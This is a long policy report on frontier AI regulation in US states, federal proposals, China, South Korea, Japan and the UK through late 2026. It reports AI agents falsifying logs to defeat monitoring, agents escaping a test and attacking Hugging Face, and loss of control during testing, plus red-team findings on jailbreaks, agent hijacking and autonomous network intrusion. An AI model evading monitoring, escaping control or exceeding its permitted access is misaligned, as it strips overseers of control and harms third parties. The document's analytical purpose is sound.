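| The agents also falsified logs to defeat the company's monitoring, which shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. | Cal OES by 16 March | Financial Services office by 9 a.m. on 4 March | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general by 9 a.m. on 4 March |
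| The company lost control of the agents, which disabled a hospital's systems, and a patient died. | Cal OES by 16 March | Financial Services office by 9 a.m. on 4 March | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general by 9 a.m. on 4 March |

Because other patients may still be in danger in the hospital case, California requires the company to warn an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on 2 March, and Illinois requires it to notify law enforcement.

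The falsified logs are the hardest case to judge. California's exception covers only a test designed to elicit deception, so a company testing hacking skills probably couldn't use it. But the company would still decide for itself whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it wanted to avoid reporting, it could argue that the agents were only trying to finish their task.

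The company may have broken the law even where no report is due. Its framework must explain how it manages risks from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight. If the framework promised continuous monitoring and nobody was watching, California can fine the company for failing to follow it, but the company would have no duty to tell the state about the event that revealed the failure. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the company discovers an incident, so poor monitoring also postpones the deadline.

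### The first year of SB 53

On 19 December 2025, before California's AI safety law took effect, Anthropic became the first major developer to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page now links to a portal where developers submit incident reports and internal-use summaries, and where the public can also report incidents.

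Outsiders don't know how many incident reports Cal OES received in 2026. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and Cal OES doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary until 1 January 2027.

The best-known incident of the year came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Pho found that the state had concluded the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener told him that the governor should have accepted the original bill, and on this point Wiener is probably right. SB 1047 would have required a report when a model's autonomous behaviour, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. New York's original act had a similar test, but the legislature replaced it with California's language four months before the hack.

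On 24 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Attorney General Rob Bonta had meanwhile opened a formal investigation, and on 29 September he subpoenaed the company (California Attorney General, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

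California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

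The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those older laws suit the facts better. Nuisance law lets a court order a company to stop endangering the public, and the unfair competition law covers misleading promises about safety. SB 53 allows only fines of up to $1 million. Bonta obtained the figure of 80 through an investigation, which also shows how little the state could learn from mandatory reports.

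#### Back towards SB 1047

Newsom responded to the incidents on 18 September with an executive order requiring state agencies to develop new safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He had also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

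The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and maintain verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

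Most of these recommendations would need legislation. They would revive the shutdown ability and mandatory safety testing in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the emergency power goes further than that bill did. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign any such bill.

### The failed moratorium and the executive order

The first serious attempt to override state laws came while SB 53 was still a draft. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money, partly to satisfy the rules on what a budget bill may contain. Republican governors and state attorneys general joined Democrats in objecting. A compromise on a five-year ban failed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.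 Late in the year, supporters tried again to pass a ban, this time through the annual defence bill, but failed.

President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some broadband funding. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override state rules, and White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress.

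An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress can override one by statute, and a federal agency can sometimes do so if Congress has given it the power. Otherwise the government must persuade a court that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal move since the order, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

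SB 53 would be difficult to challenge in court. There is no federal statute on frontier safety for it to conflict with, and its effects outside California probably don't make it unconstitutional. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A company might do better by arguing that the duty to publish a framework compels speech. The court fight so far has centred on Colorado. *Who gets to regulate AI?*, published on the website Addicting Info, calls Colorado the test case. The state's 2024 AI law dealt with discrimination in automated decisions, such as those on jobs and loans, not with frontier models.

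The order did not discourage the states most concerned with frontier models. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois followed in July. The threat to broadband funding may have mattered more to poorer and more rural states considering their own laws.

### Federal bills, from a freeze to a ban

The bills in Congress differ widely in what they would replace state law with. Representative Michael Baumgartner's American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act (2025), one of the least demanding, combined a national AI strategy with a temporary ban on state restrictions. It would have removed state duties without creating comparable federal ones.

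The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, offered more in exchange for pre-emption. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that it would override state laws on AI development for three years. Those laws plausibly include most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That is twice as often as in Illinois. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) notes that the draft would also write existing federal programmes into law.

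House Democrats opposed the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also rejected it. An AI safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). For frontier safety alone, trading state laws for federal duties looks better than critics allowed, since regular federal audits would exceed anything in SB 53. Much would depend on what the auditors had to check, and on whether Congress let the federal duties lapse or extended the freeze on state laws after three years.

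In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The penalty for releasing a model without taking part would be at least $1 million a day, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

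The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objects that the listed traits would cover models already in use. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, an activity that California's recommendations would let the state cap.

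None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

### One national rule or several state laws

Supporters of a single rule argue that a frontier model is the same product in every state, so a developer should not have to satisfy a different regulator in each. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40 per cent of the US AI market. No large company will give up that market, so three legislatures in effect set policy for the other 47 states, whose voters had no say. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that understand threats no state can assess. A state emergency office is poorly placed to judge whether a company's weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service.

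The complaint that state laws form a patchwork applies less to frontier developers than to most companies that use AI. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three statutes as already "essentially a national framework". A developer can write one framework for all three, and reporting incidents within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. The annual audit is the main additional burden. Under SB 53, Cal OES may also designate federal rules, or even a guidance document, that are at least as strict on incident reporting, and developers can then comply with those instead.

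States can also answer that Congress has had years to act. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as a way to build evidence for later regulation while the federal debate is stalled. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, make a similar case after the law's first year and think California's experience could inform federal policy. They also want the state to improve its ability to evaluate and ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents. The evidence argument is sound in principle, but in 2026 the law's definition of an incident excluded the hack from which regulators learned the most.

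The case for a national rule will become stronger if state laws diverge. A company can easily comply with three similar transparency laws, but it would struggle to operate if California capped a method of AI research that other states allowed, or ordered the shutdown of a model that hospitals in Texas relied on. Those powers are better suited to a national government, though the current one has preferred a voluntary framework for testing.

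In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Athena Smith expects the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, but thinks it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

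## Rules in China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom, 2023 to 2026

Of these four countries, only South Korea uses a compute threshold like the ones in American state laws. China requires companies to test public AI services before release, mainly to check what the services write. Japan asks companies to cooperate, and the United Kingdom tests models that developers agree to hand over.

### China

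China's main rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued jointly with six other agencies. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a laboratory that trains a model only for internal use or for sale abroad, whatever the model's size.

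Providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment for every service offered to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The narrower wording probably makes little difference to chatbots, because it comes from older Chinese rules on forums, blogs and live streams, and a general-purpose chatbot can shape opinion at least as easily as a forum.

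In practice, a company tests its own service and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which examines them and passes the file to Beijing. A company that builds an app on a model that someone else has filed usually only has to register the app with the provincial office. If officials inspect a service, the company must explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled the data and how the algorithm works.

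#### Test questions and pass marks

The tests come from a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, ethnic hatred, pornography, nine kinds of discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. For sensitive services such as medical advice, the risks also include grossly inaccurate answers.

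| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
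| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The limit on refusals stops a company from passing by making its model avoid every sensitive subject. The questions that a general model should answer must cover subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes.

The company writes its own questions and must update them at least once a month. Its bank of risky questions must include at least 50 on each of the political and discrimination risks. A model can still pass overall while failing completely on one serious risk. If 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 concern terrorism and extremism, a random draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that answers all 25 badly but everything else well scores 97.5 per cent, far above the pass mark. The same model could also pass the refusal test, in which terrorism may account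 for only 20 of 500 questions, or 4 per cent.

The T in GB/T 45654 marks the standard as recommended rather than mandatory. But according to its introduction, it supports filing and registration, and the compliance consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions considers such standards binding in practice once the regulator relies on them. CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts, such as those on copyright and personal data in training sets, while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

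#### Why content and not compute

The lead agency's main business is controlling what people read online, and training compute is almost useless for that purpose. A small, cheap model can write a banned political essay as easily as a frontier model can, and neither concerns the censors until many people use it. The measures' opening article, in Digital Policy Alert's translation, lists national security, the public interest and the "healthy development" of the technology among their aims. A filing duty that starts at public release serves these aims because it covers the models that can influence public opinion and leaves research alone.

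Under the measures, the regulator may learn of a dangerous model late or not at all. None of the 31 risks specifically concerns biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, though an official could classify some of these as "endangering national security". A Chinese company that trained a model with 10^27 operations and used it only for its own research would not have to file anything. In the EU, a company that planned to sell such a model would have to file the two-week notice.

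China has dealt with frontier risks mostly through guidance. In September 2025, its cybersecurity standards committee published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which companies can ignore without penalty. The framework discusses AI helping people with weapons, loss of control over AI, and flaws that spread through open-source models.

The 2025 standard contains little about protecting weights. Companies must separate the computers used to train a model from those used to run it, to prevent leaks and improper access, and must check regularly for backdoors. An earlier technical document, National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, also called for an assessment of the hardware and software supply chain, an urgent issue for companies that had lost access to the best American chips.

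The measures also don't mention publishing weights. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through a chat window, a programming interface or similar means. A company that only uploads a file for others to download doesn't fit that description well, and the duty to file would more naturally apply to whoever uses the file to offer a public service in China. That leaves Chinese developers fairly free to publish the open-weight models that American companies have adopted. The measures add no control on sending a model abroad, though China has a separate list of technologies that need an export licence, which has included personalised recommendation algorithms since 2020.

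#### Penalties

The regulator can warn or publicly criticise a company, order it to correct a breach, and suspend its service if it refuses. It can also have a foreign service blocked. For fines, the measures refer to China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law with effect from 1 January 2026. The most serious breaches now carry fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), but suspension is a much greater threat to a company that depends on its Chinese users. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives regulators a basis for stricter rules later, but it doesn't require developers to report training runs or test for dangerous abilities.

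### South Korea

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three sets of duties under the law: transparency rules for generative AI, broader duties for "high-impact" systems in sensitive fields, and safety requirements for frontier models. A frontier model used in a sensitive field can be subject to two sets of duties at once, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

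#### The threshold and the safety duties

Article 32 of South Korea's AI law contains the frontier duties, and the government's decree and notices supply the details. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that sets a general threshold of 10^26 operations and adds risk-based criteria. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry then decided to finalise the decree largely as drafted.

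The Korean draft, unlike the American state laws, would let a developer above the compute threshold argue that its model doesn't meet the risk criteria. EU rules also let a developer contest its classification, but the developer has to prove its case.

A developer covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and run a system for monitoring and handling safety incidents. It must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These results cover safety work on the model as a whole, whereas the summaries that California collects cover only internal use. The Act also provides for an AI Safety Research Institute, but leaves enforcement to the ministry.

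#### Foreign companies

The Act also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, and most frontier developers are foreign. Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative to deal with the ministry and submit the safety results. Under the decree, this duty applies to companies with worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million Korean users a day. *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, an article in Asia Business Daily, gives those two companies as examples. The duty may also apply to a company that the ministry has fined for ignoring an order to stop or correct a violation, according to the US International Trade Administration.

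A representative in Seoul is useful mainly because South Korean officials can't easily inspect an office in San Francisco. The representative at least gives them someone who must answer their written inquiries.

#### Fines that haven't started

South Korean officials prefer to order a correction before punishing anyone, and fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000), according to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists failing to appoint a representative, refusing an inspection and disobeying a corrective order among the grounds for a fine. A company that neglects its safety duties would therefore normally be fined only if it ignored an order to correct the problem.

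For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is one millionth of that revenue. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, until late January 2027 at the earliest. It generally won't open investigations during this period either, though the International Trade Administration notes an exception for serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations.

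Yoo reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the safety duties, so they are in force, although breaking them carries no penalty for now. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* is more critical. It says the grace period lasts several years, longer than the minimum the ministry announced, and quotes official documents that compare its effect to a "regulatory moratorium". It also interprets the government's renaming of the law's central body, from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, as a shift from oversight towards economic growth.

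Critics are right that a $20,000 fine will not change any frontier developer's plans. But large companies usually obey clear government orders in markets where they want to keep selling, and a developer that has already written a safety framework for California can comply with little extra work. The South Korean ministry's ability to judge what it receives is a greater weakness. If nobody there can check a risk assessment, it adds little to the one already published online for California.

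### Japan

Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion law on 28 May 2025, and all of it was in force by 1 September. The law mostly encourages AI research and use. It created an AI Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, and required the government to write a national AI plan.

The law has no compute threshold, revenue threshold or list of dangerous uses. Companies that develop or use AI have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then give the companies guidance and advice. The law sets no fines for companies that decline to follow the guidance, but officials have said the government could publicly name a company in a bad enough case.

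Naming works best on companies that depend on Japanese customers and good relations with ministries. It would have much less effect on an obscure foreign developer whose weights people download anonymously. Although this law has no fines, other Japanese laws still apply to what people do with AI, including those on crime, copyright and personal data.

Japan has had an AI Safety Institute since February 2024. It publishes guides to evaluating AI systems and testing them with simulated attacks, but it can't compel a developer to provide a model. The government also led the G7's work on a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI. The G7 countries agreed the code in October 2023, and it lists model weights among the things developers should secure. Companies can publish reports through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development on how they follow the code. To show good faith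 in Japan, a frontier developer can send officials that report, along with the tests it has already run for other governments.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has done more frontier testing than most governments without requiring any of it. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. That November he announced a testing institute, the AI Safety Institute, at a summit at Bletchley Park, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) recounts. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

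Developers work with the institute voluntarily and face no penalty for refusing. The institute has no statutory power, and British regulators can't test an AI system before release or block its release, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

#### What the institute has found

Much of the AI Security Institute's best-known work measures whether a model can break into computer networks. Its staff build a simulated network, called a cyber range, and let the model attack it without human help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. A newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a range called Cooling Tower, which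 no model had previously solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

The newer version kept the same name, which complicates any law that requires a single test before release. A company could pass that test and then improve the model through further training until the results no longer applied.

The AI Security Institute then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports on the hardest range, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

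| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists reasons for caution: the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

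These conditions make the test easier than attacking a real company with the public version of the model. They probably don't explain the whole result, since GPT-5.6 Sol, the control, never succeeded. Testing without safeguards is also the most relevant test if someone steals the weights, because a thief can remove the safeguards. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The government could warn potential victims, but it had no power to make OpenAI do anything about the model, which was already on sale.

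#### When developers stay away

AI companies give the UK AI Security Institute access to their models voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had skipped the institute's testing, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report in which a senior US official described this as standing policy for every new frontier model from an American company.

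The Astra tests show that OpenAI didn't cut the institute off permanently. But if the Americans test a model first, the British may see it too late to influence its release. A British law could require access as a condition of selling in the UK, but it couldn't stop the US government from asking developers to withhold that access. A developer facing both demands would probably obey the US government, which controls its exports. Germany also wants independent expertise and decided in June 2026 to found its own institute.

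#### The bill that hasn't come

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the promise in softer terms. In a debate on 4 June 2026, a member of the House of Lords told ministers that the country already had the knowledge and legislative capability to act, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes debates. By early December 2026 the UK still had no law on frontier AI.

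Pressure increased after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 4 September, in a letter published by the UK Parliament, the chair of a Commons science committee asked the government which reporting requirements applied to such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, called for a wide-ranging AI bill. It wants a single statutory regulator with power to punish wrongdoing, duties of care at every stage from design to use, and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. The committee made 20 recommendations, and the government had two months to answer them (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). Such a bill would resemble the EU's AI Act more than California's SB 53, since it would cover decisions about jobs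 and benefits as well as frontier models.

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, deals more directly with frontier AI. It identifies ten gaps in British rules, including that the state can't demand access to a model, doesn't require incident reports and can't halt a deployment. The committee also found too few controls on how companies use unreleased models internally, and too few safeguards for "irreversible release", which includes publishing weights. It acknowledged that American and Chinese companies, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. This makes regulation harder but doesn't justify inaction, because the EU and South Korea both regulate foreign developers that sell in their markets.

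#### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out his own plan before a committee of MPs on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
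- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham worried most about recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute will publish proposed international standards for discussion, and Burnham offered its services to other countries. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

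The G20 is a sensible place to seek a compact, because its members include the United States, China, South Korea, Japan and the EU. It works by political agreement, so a compact would bind developers only where governments turned it into law. Britain is asking other countries to guarantee independent checks and fast incident reports, but it has not yet passed a law that would let it require either from a company in London.

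The announcement did include one bill, on cybersecurity. The bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would extend the rules to data centres. A data centre that holds a frontier model's weights might then have to report a break-in, even though the company that trained the model would have no such duty under AI law.

### Selling one model in all four countries

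Suppose a developer has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wants to offer it as a public chatbot in all four countries in early 2027.

| | China | South Korea | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Public service able to influence opinion | 10^26 operations, plus risk criteria | None specific to frontier models | The developer's consent |
| Work before launch | Content tests and filing | Risk assessment, incident system, results to the ministry | None required | None required; testing by agreement |
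| Who checks | Internet regulator and its provincial offices | Ministry of Science and ICT | Central government, if problems arise | AI Security Institute |
| Penalty | Suspension, blocking, fines | Corrective order, then up to 30 million won once the grace period ends | Possible public naming | None |

The developer can use one safety file in South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom. A framework written for California or the EU covers most of what South Korea requires. The developer would add an explanation of how the Korean risk criteria apply and submit the file through its representative. If the British institute has tested the model's hacking ability, the developer can use the results to support the Korean assessment and answer questions from Japan. Sharing the results is easier if the agreement with the institute allows it, because details of how a model breaks into networks are themselves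 dangerous.

Developers need to test their models separately for China, because a report on biological weapons and cyberattacks doesn't show how often a model produces content that Chinese officials forbid. A high score on the Chinese questions is also almost no evidence of whether the model can hack a network. Only the tests for discrimination and privacy overlap much with the testing developers do for other countries.

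A company can't reach the 90 per cent mark in the main Chinese test by filtering out bad answers, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's original output before any other processing. The company may have to train a separate version for China, which would need its own safety tests if the company also wants to use it elsewhere.

The British tests are optional, but they could determine the launch date. An American developer that wants to include the British institute's results in its Korean file may have to wait until officials in Washington have finished their own tests.

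## Voluntary federal testing in the United States, 2024 to 2026

The US government, like the British one, tests frontier models before release only when developers agree to provide them. It began doing so in 2024 through a small institute in the Commerce Department. In June 2026 an executive order gave a leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The order also created a classified test of how well models can hack, which is also voluntary for companies.

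### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give it access to major new models before and after their public release, and the institute would send back its findings and suggest safety improvements. The agreements gave the institute no power to delay a release.

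The institute published its first results jointly with its British counterpart. In November 2024 it reported that publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) had in most cases defeated the safeguards it tested on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December it reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved 45 per cent of 40 public hacking exercises, compared with 35 per cent for the best other model tested.

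President Trump kept the institute after he revoked the order that had created the 2023 reporting duty. In June 2025 his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on foreign models. CAISI continued to work with both companies. That summer its staff found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

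CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the same test. Those results could help a company choose a model, but they came too late to affect DeepSeek's decision to publish the weights.

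In early 2026 the Commerce Department announced that CAISI had signed pre-release testing agreements with frontier developers, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

### Mythos and the cancelled signing

On his first day in office, Trump set out to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (5 May 2026) described his White House as preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. The change followed Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public over safety concerns. Mythos was one of a new class of models that could find security flaws in software very quickly and precisely.

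A model like Mythos helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters a great deal who gets it first. Banks, hospitals and software makers that have it some weeks before everyone else can find and repair flaws in their own systems. That gave an administration opposed to regulation a reason to want a role before models are released. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became unusually influential in AI policy after Mythos, and the White House drafted an executive order.

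On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already flying to Washington, the White House cancelled it. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry concern that a voluntary review could become a de facto licensing system.

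Trump also faced opposing pressure to make testing of advanced models mandatory. Days earlier, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in his political movement had urged him to do so.

Trump signed the order privately on 2 June, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump Issues Executive Order To Boost Advanced AI ‘Innovation And Security’*. The leaked draft had provided for a 90-day window before release, but the signed version gave the government up to 30 days. The cut reduced the delay for companies and made the testers' job more manageable. Neil Chilson, who had criticised the 2023 reporting duty, pointed to a recent three-month period in which developers had released six models. At that rate, testers would be working on about six models at once if they had 90 days for each, and about two if they had 30, though they would have to finish each in a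 third of the time.

The delay before the public gets a model may shrink by less than one would expect from the numbers. The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mostly concerns the government's own computers. It requires agencies to strengthen their networks, hire cybersecurity specialists and set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian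 networks, 60 days to complete two tasks.

The first was to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to choose a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how close its model came to the threshold.

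The second was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose which trusted partners get early access

To protect the developer, the government's access is conditional on appropriate requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure. These matter because a government copy of the model could also be stolen. But under section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose model leaked from a federal laboratory would need to rely on a contract or another law.

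Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only section 3, so officials keep their powers under other laws, such as the export controls that the government used against Anthropic's models the same month.

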